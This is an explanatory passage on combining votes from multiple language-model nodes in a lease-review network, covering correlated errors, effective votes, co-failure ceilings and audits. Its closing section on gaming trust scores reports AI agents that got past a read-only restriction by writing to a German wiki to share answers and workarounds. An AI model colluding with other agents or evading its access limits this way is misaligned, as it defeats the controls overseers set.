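Finally, the organiser has to review answers it has already accepted, and the CUSUM helps to date the change. As *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains, the running total equals the strongest evidence for a change over all possible starting points. The best estimate of when B changed is therefore just after its total was last zero. If that was 40 controls ago, B has handled about 800 leases since, and the organiser should go back a little further because the estimate is rough.

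A lawyer won't need to review most of those leases. Reducing B's weight from 1.39 to 0.41 lowers the total for whichever answer B supported by 0.98, so on a two-answer question it can reverse the verdict only if B was on the winning side and the lead was less than 0.98. If B turns out to be no better than guessing, that limit rises to 1.39. A program can recount the stored votes in seconds and give the lawyer a list of the verdicts that changed, starting with the leases that customers have already acted on.

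## How many independent votes a pool of models contains

Two nodes that tend to be wrong about the same leases provide less evidence than two that err separately. The effective number of votes measures this loss. It is the number of independent voters that would provide as much information as the actual pool.

### Deriving the number

For each task, give every node a 1 if it is wrong and a 0 if it is right. Suppose there are *k* nodes, their scores all have the same variance *v*, and every pair has the same correlation *r*. The average score on a task is the share of nodes that are wrong. To get its variance, add the *k* variances and the *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rv*, and divide by *k*²:

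$$\frac{kv+k(k-1)rv}{k^2}=\frac{v}{k}\,\big[1+(k-1)r\big]$$

With *n* independent nodes, the variance would be *v*/*n*. The two are equal when

$$n=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

This is the effective number of votes. If some pairs are more correlated than others, *r* is their mean. The formula can also be written as

$$\frac1n=r+\frac{1-r}{k}$$

Adding nodes shrinks only the second term, so if *r* is positive, the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/*r*. When *r* is 0.25, seven nodes count as 2.8 votes, a hundred count as 3.9, and no pool counts as more than 4.

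The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, where people sampled from the same group often give similar answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) credits the equivalent result for votes to Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992).

The number describes variance, so it doesn't translate directly into accuracy. In the earlier example where every sixth task contained a trap, *r* is 0.24 and the seven nodes count as 2.9 independent votes. Their majority is right 81% of the time, while the majority of three independent nodes with the same individual accuracy would be right 78% of the time.

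The correlation should also be measured between errors, not answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) asked five models to classify software packages. The number of "yes" votes per package varied about 3.1 times as much as it would have if the models had answered independently, so the paper counts the five as 1.6 independent evaluations. But five perfect models would always agree, and this method would count them as one vote. An organiser can distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct answers only when the correct answers are known, so measuring *r* requires control tasks.

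### Nine judges worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to classify the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. The correct answer was the most common one among 100 people. Each model was wrong on 28–36% of the pairs.

The nine models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which makes the models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Five of them would be equivalent to 1.96 on average, so the other four added about a fifth of a vote. At this correlation, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6 votes.

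Kohli also used a simulation to estimate how accurate the panel would have been if the models had erred independently. It used each model's rate of each kind of mistake on easy, medium and hard items, with difficulty measured by how much people disagreed. Independent voters would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member (71.8%). The real panel's unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.98% for independent voters.

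Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 items. SNLI is a similar task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, models choose which of two explanations fits a pair of observations, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two chatbot replies.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best single model | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
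| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the output more random hardly changed the result on the main test. Asking the models to reason step by step made it slightly worse, at 1.94 effective votes.

People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people happened not to choose. This probably explains part of the correlation. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and the explanation fits RewardBench less well because it has definite answers.

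The problem persists with newer models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on the three sentence and explanation tasks. The panel was equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. This implies a mean correlation of 0.43 to 0.49, higher than in Kohli's panel, although the 32 include several versions of the same models.

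Li and colleagues also show that the number of independent votes depends on what one measures. The figure of about two treats all wrong answers alike. When they compared the models' labels with the full spread of human labels, the panel was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people, and its errors were as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 people. In a vote with many possible answers, two nodes that make different mistakes do less harm than two that make the same one, so a count that treats all wrong answers alike may be too low.

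Models also make correlated errors on numerical questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave 15 small models Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Two models' errors on the same question, averaged over repeated attempts, had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. At that level, a pool of any size is worth at most about 1.6 independent votes.

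### When models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the largest study of shared mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

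Even independent models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If three wrong options attract 60%, 30% and 10% of mistaken models, two independent models that are both wrong will agree 46% of the time. It hardly matters to an organiser whether nodes copy one another or independently choose the same tempting option, because the wrong answer gets their votes either way.

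Models from the same company agreed on errors slightly more often. The difference was 2 points on the first leaderboard after adjusting for accuracy, and 7 points on the second after adjusting for accuracy and other characteristics. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which closely resemble D and E in the lease network, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

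Shared errors also distort marking. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, this method overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the marker, because wrong answers that matched the marker's own counted as correct. If an organiser lets an AI model mark the controls, nodes that share its mistakes will therefore tend to get inflated trust scores.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, and the worst scored 0.577. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, about 19 fewer correct answers than Gemini alone. The vote would have scored more than 0.98 if the models had erred independently, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

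The answers clustered by ability more than by company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. So the presence of seven companies in the lease network would be weak evidence of seven independent opinions.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that legal reliability must come from better models or from consulting authoritative sources, not from consensus. Their result is strong evidence against giving 15 very unequal models equal votes. It is less informative about weighted voting, which they didn't test. With log-odds weights for four options, the six best models could have outvoted the other nine, but it is unknown whether that would have been enough to beat Gemini.

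### Why weights help some pools and not others

Kohli tried several ways of weighting the nine models. The best stable result came from the Dawid–Skene method, which closed 11% of the gap between the majority vote and independent voters on AlphaNLI but did worse than a majority vote on the main test. Weights based on the correlations between models closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

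In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, by contrast, nine small models each gave one answer, and weights fitted to graded answers improved the vote's score by ten points.

Much of the difference comes from how unequal the members were. The small models' accuracies ranged from 24% to 75%, so equal voting let very weak models outvote good ones, which left many errors for weighting to correct. Even so, the weighted vote was less accurate than the best single model.

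Kohli weighted each model by its accuracy, which ranged only from 64% to 72% on the main test. With weights that similar, any five models outweigh the other four, and in a three-way split any four outweigh any three. The weights could therefore change the verdict only on the 11 items where the vote was tied. Log-odds weights calculated from the same error rates would have had the same limitation. Weighting gained only 0.2 points, but a gain that small would be expected even without correlated errors, so it isn't strong evidence that correlation makes weighting ineffective.

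Correlation still explains why the panel was so far below 94%. The correlation may also have been lower among the small models. When two of them were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42–44% of the time, compared with 60% on the first of Kim's leaderboards. This fits the finding that weaker models share fewer errors, although the small models and the leaderboard models answered different questions. The small models also had different strengths, since the best one overall was not the best at maths.

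Pools of strong, similar models tend to gain little from voting. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of twelve models scored 88.0% on medical questions, while the best single model scored 88.3%. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, the best model and the top three together both scored 0.900, while the top five and top seven each scored 0.911.

The effective number of votes doesn't predict whether a pool will beat its best member. On SNLI, Kohli's best model was 6.5 points better than the panel. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, found a mean correlation of 0.36 and about 2.6 effective votes, similar to Kohli's panel, but its panel outperformed every individual judge. The gap on SNLI suggests that Kohli's models were quite unequal, yet weighting them by accuracy gained nothing. Log-odds weights separate strong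 models from weak ones more sharply and might have helped, but nobody has reported that test. No study has varied inequality and correlation separately to show how much each affects whether a pool beats its best member.

### Counting copies once

Kohli argues that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel equivalent to about two. This is right if all nodes are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, because equal weights are then optimal. But if the correlation is concentrated in a few nodes, the organiser can recover some of the loss by weighting nodes unequally.

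In the lease network, D, E and F are copies of one model, and the other nodes err independently. Three of the 21 possible pairs have a correlation of 1 and the rest 0, so the mean correlation is 1/7. Under the formula, seven equal votes count as 3.8 independent votes. If D, E and F share one vote, the pool counts as 5, the number of different models it contains.

In the earlier vote where B, D, E and F outvoted A and C, counting the copies once reversed the verdict. The total weights show why:

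| How the organiser counts D, E and F | A and C | B, D, E and F | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters | 2.60 | 3.93 | B, D, E and F |
| One voter | 2.60 | 2.23 | A and C |

Real copies don't always agree. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated answers from one model. At those levels, three copies count as between 1.0 and 1.5 independent votes. A rough correction divides each copy's weight by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of copies and *r* is the correlation among them. In this example, A and C win if *r* is above about 0.54.

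The organiser can find copies by comparing which control tasks the nodes got wrong. D and E each failed 15 of the 50 controls. If their errors were unrelated, they would share four or five failures on average, and the chance of failing exactly the same 15 would be about one in two trillion. Weaker correlations are much harder to measure. With 50 controls, an estimate can easily be off by 0.2 or more, and Kohli found that the effective number of votes became stable only after 200–300 items.

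The organiser shouldn't merge nodes just because their answers are similar. A and B agree on 74% of two-option questions only because both are usually right, and giving them a single shared vote would discard good evidence.

### Choosing nodes that fail differently

An organiser with many candidates can also try to build a more independent pool. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that if errors on two-option questions are independent, the best pool of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, it proposes starting with the most informative model and adding one model at a time. Each new model is the one with the largest gain

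$$\text{gain}(j)=I(Y;\,X_j\mid X_S)$$

Here *Y* is the true answer, *X<sub>j</sub>* is the candidate's answer and *X<sub>S</sub>* is the answers of the models already chosen. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which learning the candidate's answer reduces uncertainty about the true one. A strong model adds little if its answers repeat information already in the pool, and so does an unusual model whose answers are mostly random.

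The paper tested this on 12 models and 8,366 true-or-false versions of medical questions. It used 80% of the questions to choose the models and learn how to combine their answers, and the rest for testing. The five chosen models had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate. On a test of general knowledge, six chosen models had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate. The gains were smaller on film reviews, where the models' errors were very highly correlated.

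Putting too much weight on variety gave worse results. A rule that rewarded accuracy but penalised similar answers selected a model with 66% accuracy as the second member of the medical pool, although several available models were about 80% accurate. The error rate of the pool selected by this rule levelled off at around 17.3%.

The same paper derives a limit on what any pool can achieve. It assumes that each model has a hidden score on each question and is wrong when the score falls below a threshold. If all models have accuracy α and their hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of even an unlimited pool, combined in the best possible way, is

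$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The medical pool had an average ρ of 0.55. At that level, models that are each 80% accurate could never get below an error rate of about 13%. This ρ is higher than the *r* in the formula for effective votes, because it describes the hidden scores and not the errors themselves.

This selection method needs thousands of marked answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose one that needs none. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file compressor to measure how much structure two texts share:

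$$\text{distance}=\frac{C_{\text{joined}}-C_{\text{shorter}}}{C_{\text{longer}}}$$

Each *C* is a compressed length. The program compresses the two texts separately, which gives a shorter and a longer file, and then compresses them joined. If the first text helps the compressor predict the second, the joined file is short and the distance is small. The researchers then shuffled the bytes in each answer and repeated the measurement to remove the part of the distance due only to length and the mix of characters.

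Pairs of models with a greater corrected distance shared fewer wrong answers on each of the ten tests, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22, and it weakened to −0.11 when similarity of meaning was measured with a stronger embedding model.

Tieman and Markou then looked at every group of five models and selected the 200 most diverse. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups with similarly accurate members. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions but were no more accurate on those they answered.

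Differences in meaning were a poorer guide to shared mistakes. With the compression measure held fixed, models whose answers differed more in meaning did not share fewer wrong answers. In drift clustering, an organiser therefore can't assume that picking one node from each cluster of embeddings gives an independent pool. The clusters show which nodes write similar things, so the organiser still has to check whether the chosen nodes make the same mistakes.

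Li and colleagues report that replacing only one or two members of a panel of the most accurate models raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and the variety of its errors by 25–56%. The removed models ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. But Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items. With thousands of possible panels, some would score slightly higher by luck, so the gains in accuracy may not hold on new tasks.

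Even a perfect choice of committee may not be worth much. On the medical questions in *From Small to Large*, the best possible four-model committee, identified with hindsight, beat the best single model by 1.1 points and cost 3.1 times as much to run.

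## Errors that every node shares

If every node in the lease network overlooks the same clause, all seven answers are wrong, and no set of weights can produce a right one. The co-failure rate, β, is the share of tasks on which every node in the pool is wrong. It limits how accurate any vote can be.

### The ceiling on any vote

A vote returns one of the answers that the nodes gave. If all of those answers are wrong, so is the result. The vote is therefore wrong on at least a share β of tasks:

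$$\text{accuracy of any vote}\le 1-\beta$$

The proof doesn't depend on the weights, so the limit is the same for a plain majority, log-odds weights, the most central answer, or a program that picks one node for each task. Only a perfect chooser, which finds the right answer whenever at least one node has given it, would reach the limit. This is an old result in research on combining classifiers, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies it to language models.

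The shared error rate also limits how far a vote can improve on the best node. If the best node is wrong on 10% of leases, including 4% that every node gets wrong, then at least one other node is right on each of the remaining 6%. A vote can therefore beat the best node by at most 6 percentage points.

If the different models in the lease network err independently, all seven nodes are wrong on only 0.12% of two-option questions (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, counting D, E and F once). But if 4% of leases contain an unusual clause that every node misreads, the highest accuracy that voting can reach drops to about 96%. Adding more nodes that misread the same clause doesn't raise that limit.

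### Same correlations, different ceilings

The correlations between pairs of nodes don't determine β. Chen proves this with an example in which two pools each contain three nodes, X, Y and Z, and face four equally common kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Wrong in pool 1 | Wrong in pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Y | X |
| 3 | X and Z | Y |
| 4 | Y and Z | Z |

In both pools, each node is wrong half the time, and any two nodes are wrong together on a quarter of tasks, just as often as independent nodes would be. The errors of any two nodes are therefore uncorrelated, so both pools have three effective votes. But the co-failure rate, the share of tasks on which all three nodes are wrong, is 0 in pool 1 and 25% in pool 2.

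On two-option questions, however, a majority vote would be right on 75% of tasks in pool 2 but only 25% in pool 1. At least one node in pool 1 is always right, but the wrong nodes usually outnumber the right ones. A high ceiling means only that a better method could find the right answer.

### Sixty-seven models failing together

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from leading models of June 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to small open ones. The main test was MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems with free-form answers. Chen also tested smaller pools of models on programming and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

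| Test | Models | All models wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder maths problems | 67 | 13 of 298 (4.4%) | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | below 3% |
| GPQA, free-form answers | 18 | 10 of 79 (12.7%) | 6.2–22.0% |

On MATH-500, the best single model was right 83.6% of the time and the ceiling was 94.8%. Chen left out dedicated reasoning models, which tend to be stronger at maths, so a current pool would probably fail together less often on these problems.

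Chen then tested whether the correlations between pairs of models could predict the 5.2% co-failure rate. The test used a statistical model with normally distributed hidden scores, like the formula for the medical pool, and correlations chosen to match how often each pair failed together. It predicted a rate of 2.3%, less than half the real figure. A simpler version with one correlation for all pairs predicted 2.1%.

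The prediction is too low because some problems seem to defeat every model at once. Suppose a share π of tasks does this, and on all other tasks each model is wrong independently with probability *a*. For *m* models, the co-failure rate is

$$\beta=\pi+(1-\pi)\,a^m$$

If π is 5% and *a* is 20%, two models fail together on 8.8% of tasks and seven models on just over 5%. The rate never falls below 5%, however many models are added. Chen proves that a one-correlation model fitted to the same pairs would wrongly predict that the rate falls towards zero. In the real data, too, the one-correlation prediction was accurate for pairs, but the actual rate for all 67 models was about 2.5 times the prediction (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4).

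### Why free-form answers are worse

The two GPQA rows use the same questions, although only 79 of the 130 had complete free-form results. Removing the answer options raised the co-failure rate from about zero to 12.7%. Among the 11 models tested on both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference. If 18 models each guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is less than 1%. With 52 models, at least one will almost certainly be right. A co-failure rate near zero on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that any model can answer them without guessing, and voting can't easily separate lucky guesses from answers based on knowledge.

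The 12.7% figure is uncertain. Five AI judges marked the free-form answers by majority vote. The rate would have been 3.8% if one judge's approval had been enough, and 24.1% if all five had needed to approve. The free-form pool was also smaller, which by itself makes co-failure more likely, but leaving out the questions without complete results probably lowered the rate, because they were harder than the rest.

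The lease network's nodes should therefore be tested in the format they will use. A multiple-choice quiz about leases could give an estimated ceiling near 100%, while the same nodes might all omit the contradiction about the boiler in free-form summaries.

The ceiling is also hard to reach. On a mixture of easier tests with 15 models, the best model was right 92.3% of the time, and a perfect chooser would have been right 96.7%. Chen tried four programs that pick a model for each question, and the most successful beat the best single model by about half a percentage point.

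### Estimating the ceiling from control tasks

An organiser can estimate β by counting the control tasks that every node failed. If all seven nodes failed the same 2 of the 50 controls, the estimate is 4%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 14%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 86% to 99.5%. Even if there were no controls that every node failed, β could still be nearly 6%. To be 95% confident that β is below 1%, the organiser needs about 300 controls with no co-failures.

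Chen suggests doing this calculation before building a voting system. If even an optimistic estimate of the ceiling is barely above the best node's accuracy, the extra nodes won't improve accuracy enough to justify running them.

The controls should be open-ended and as hard as live work. If they are easier, as controls tend to be, the estimate will probably be too low.

A wrong answer key has the opposite effect. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models' answers with the key for MMStar, a set of questions about images. On 8.9% of the questions, every model whose answer the program could read chose the same option, and the key gave a different one. Some of these disagreements are probably errors in the key, but models also share mistakes, so the paper recommends that people check the questions. The lease organiser should likewise have a lawyer re-examine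 any control that all seven nodes fail.

### Answers that no single node gave

The ceiling applies only if the final answer is one that a node gave. Suppose A's summary includes the contradiction about the boiler but gives the wrong notice period, and B's gives the right notice period but omits the contradiction. Under strict marking both summaries fail, but an editor could combine their correct parts into one that passes. Voting on each claim separately can also combine the correct parts. The co-failure rate then applies to each claim, and a contradiction that every node missed will still be missing from the combined summary.

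Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, tested whether a model can do this kind of combining. Qwen3-4B, a small model, read four earlier attempts at a competition maths problem and then gave its own answer. For comparison, it also solved the problem without seeing the attempts.

| Right answers among the four attempts | Vote | Reading the attempts | Solving afresh |
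|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| One | 15.6% | 67.2% | 43.0% |
| Two or more | 96.0% | 88.7% | 59.7% |

When every attempt was wrong, reading them sometimes led to a correct answer, which voting among them could not do. Solving the problem again from scratch worked better, so seeing the wrong attempts seems to have hurt more than it helped. Even solutions to unrelated problems lowered accuracy, so the length of the prompt may have been part of the cause.

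The model could combine partial answers when the attempts contained all the parts it needed. In an artificial task, the right answer was the sum of two numbers, each of which appeared in a different wrong attempt. The model solved 76.7% of these problems after reading the attempts and none without them. Lease summaries seem closer to this task than to competition maths, because different nodes can easily find different facts, but nobody has tested this.

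*Compute as Teacher* (2025) reports that on about 1% of all questions, every attempt was wrong but combining them produced a right answer. As Farmanfarmaian's comparison shows, this doesn't prove that combining helped, because another independent attempt might have done as well.

### False agreement between two models

The smallest case of a shared error involves two models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between these errors. The rate of false agreement is

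$$FA=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. If A accepts 10% of false claims and B accepts 20%, both would accept 2% if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.3 adds 3.6 points, for a total of 5.6%. B would then disagree with only 44% of A's errors, and the organiser would see the two nodes agree on the rest.

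Gorbett and colleagues measured this with 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, including simple facts, common misconceptions and statements about a passage of text. The researchers read each model's verdict from its yes-or-no output and from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. After they adjusted for how often each method said yes, pairs of outputs falsely agreed on 13.3% of false claims and pairs of probes on 9.1%. The probes' lower rate came from higher accuracy rather than more independent errors.

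The researchers then used probes to test whether pairing different families helps.

| Type of probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing different families lowered the correlation but barely changed false agreement. The formula helps explain this. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing both error rates to 17% instead would help slightly more. Two of the five families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which also made the mixed pairs look worse.

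Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so an organiser should measure the errors of the nodes it plans to use instead of relying on their makers' names. The family results come from probes, though, and the lease organiser can't inspect the internals of other people's nodes.

### Asking about a claim and its opposite

The formula requires labelled claims, but Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't. Each model separately judges a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which claim that is. The rate of false agreement is therefore at least the share of claim pairs on which this happens.

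In one example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Both models accept the false claim in ten pairs.

| What both models do | Pairs | What the organiser can tell without an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the true claim and the false one | 6 | Both models have made a mistake |
| Accept the false claim and reject the true one | 4 | Nothing, because correct models would look just as consistent |

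The true rate of false agreement is 10%, and the test proves that it is at least 6%. The remaining 4 percentage points are errors called "flips". No consistency check can find them, because swapping which claim is true would turn each flip into a correct verdict without changing anything the organiser can see.

The share of shared errors that the test catches depends heavily on the models. It caught 71–98% of false agreements between the models' ordinary outputs, partly because many of the models answered yes too often. Adjusted for that bias, the range was 30–78%. For probes trained on both halves of each pair, it was 5–77%. A low count of contradictions doesn't prove that a node is safe, because a node that has learned to be consistent will rarely contradict itself.

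Estimates based on agreement can't reliably measure shared errors. When models judged film reviews, the Dawid and Skene method's upper estimate of false agreement was below the real rate for most pairs, because the method counted shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

In the lease network, the organiser could ask all seven nodes whether the lease makes the tenant pay for the boiler and, separately, whether it doesn't. If every node answers yes to both, they have all made the same mistake. The two statements must be exact opposites, though. "The tenant pays" and "the landlord pays" are not, because both are false if the two split the bill. Answering yes to both might also be reasonable if two clauses of the lease contradict each other, so someone has to check the wording before treating a double yes as an error.

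### Auditing the reasoning

Another approach examines the arguments behind the answers instead of counting votes. Yang and colleagues' program merges matching steps from different agents into a tree. Wherever the agents diverge, an auditor model compares the branches, using the shared steps before the split and the next few steps of each branch. The researchers trained the auditor on cases with known answers so that it wouldn't simply follow the larger group.

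They tested this with groups of three small agents. The table shows how often each method chose the right answer on two sets of maths problems when most of the agents were right and when only a minority were.

| Method | School maths, majority right | School maths, minority right | Competition maths, majority right | Competition maths, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
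| AI judge reading whole answers | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| Auditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

The auditor recovered most of the correct answers that had been outvoted and rarely overturned a correct majority. It used about 45% fewer tokens than the judge because it read only the parts where the agents differed.

On two sets of factual questions, none of the three agents had the right answer in 83.1% and 76.2% of the majority vote's errors, and the auditor corrected none of these. Those figures imply co-failure rates of about 58% and 31%, and so accuracy ceilings of about 42% and 69%. Auditing raised accuracy from 29.8% to 34.2% on the first set and from 59.9% to 63.4% on the second, closing a little over a third of the gap to the ceiling in each case.

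Auditing also left every unanimous answer unchanged. On the first set, agents were unanimous on 40% of questions, and 62% of those answers were wrong. These were small models on hard questions, so stronger nodes should do better. But the auditor still has nothing to compare when every node gives the same answer.

### Checking against outside evidence

Information that the nodes didn't use can reveal a unanimous mistake. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions. On three tests, all eight agreed on 55–59% of questions, and 13.4–22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder test, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

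The researchers then retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer on the three tests and asked again. Wrong answers changed 14.0–26.5% of the time and right ones only 3.3–5.5%. This difference is useful, but a change doesn't prove an error. Suppose 15% of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and the counter-evidence changes 20% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. It would change 30 wrong answers and 34 right ones, and leave 120 wrong answers unchanged.

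An organiser should therefore use changed answers to choose which leases a lawyer reads, rather than accept the new answers automatically. In this example, the lawyer would find 30 errors by reading 64 leases chosen this way, compared with about 10 in 64 leases chosen at random.

The evidence must also be independent of what the nodes have already seen. Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that several agents may inherit the same faulty search result, so a large voting margin can reflect one mistake. If all seven nodes relied on an outdated guide to housing law, checking their answer against that guide would not reveal the error. The organiser should check it against the current statute instead.

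### Sending unanimous answers to people

If organisers send only close votes to a lawyer, as many would, the lawyer never sees a unanimous mistake. Strong agreement isn't a good reason to skip the check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that when an older model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts at a GPQA question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed students' mistakes in maths tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.76–0.78 with one another but only 0.52–0.60 with the human reference.

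People can find errors that every node shares by checking a random sample of unanimous answers. For *SynthAVE*, an expert reviewed 400 product labels that matched the AI panel's majority verdict, including 100 on which the panel was unanimous. The expert disagreed with 12 labels, none of them from the unanimous group. Finding no errors in 100 labels is encouraging, but still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

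When an audit samples suspicious categories more heavily, the organiser has to weight the results. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), two rounds of AI review had agreed on labels for 1,400 cybersecurity tasks. People rechecked 90 of the tasks without seeing the AI labels and found 2 wrong labels. Both were in a category of 149 tasks, of which people had checked 25. Scaling up gives about 12 wrong labels in that category, or 0.85% of all 1,400, compared with an unweighted rate of 2.2%. According to the paper, this isn't an upper limit, since categories with no observed errors may still contain some.

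If 3% of the lease network's unanimous verdicts are wrong, a lawyer who checks 100 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The lawyer should write down an answer before seeing the nodes' verdict, because seven matching answers could easily sway a tired reader. A random sample will miss most of the mistakes, but finding one can lead to others. If all seven nodes misread a break clause, the organiser can search past leases for similar wording and send those to the lawyer next.

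## Copied nodes, collusion and scores that reward agreement

If a high trust score brings an operator more work or better pay, the operator has a reason to fake one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) lists collusion as one of three key ways that systems of many AI agents fail, alongside miscoordination and conflict. An operator may not need partners, because one person can run several nodes under different names.

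### How operators can game a score

An operator can gain extra votes by running many nodes, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. The usual defence is an entry requirement for each node, such as a deposit, an identity check or a long test. If a false identity costs $50 to set up and earns $20 a month, the attack loses money if the organiser detects the node within two and a half months. But strict entry requirements also put off honest volunteers, and they won't stop someone who wants to control a verdict worth thousands of dollars. The organiser should also make nodes share one vote if they have the same operator or fail the same controls.

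A lazy node that sees node A's answer before the deadline can reword it and earn a score close to A's. The vote then counts A's opinion twice. The defence is to keep answers sealed until all of them have arrived. In a network with no organiser, each node can first publish a code computed from its answer and a secret random number, then reveal both after the deadline. A changed answer would no longer match the code. Without the random number, a copier could compute the codes for "yes" and "no" and see which one A had published.

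Sealing fails if nodes have another way to communicate. Clark's *Import AI 472* describes AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, that were supposed to read the web but not write to it. They found a way to write to an obscure German wiki, where they left 18,000 posts sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. Sealing also can't stop an operator from submitting one answer through several nodes.

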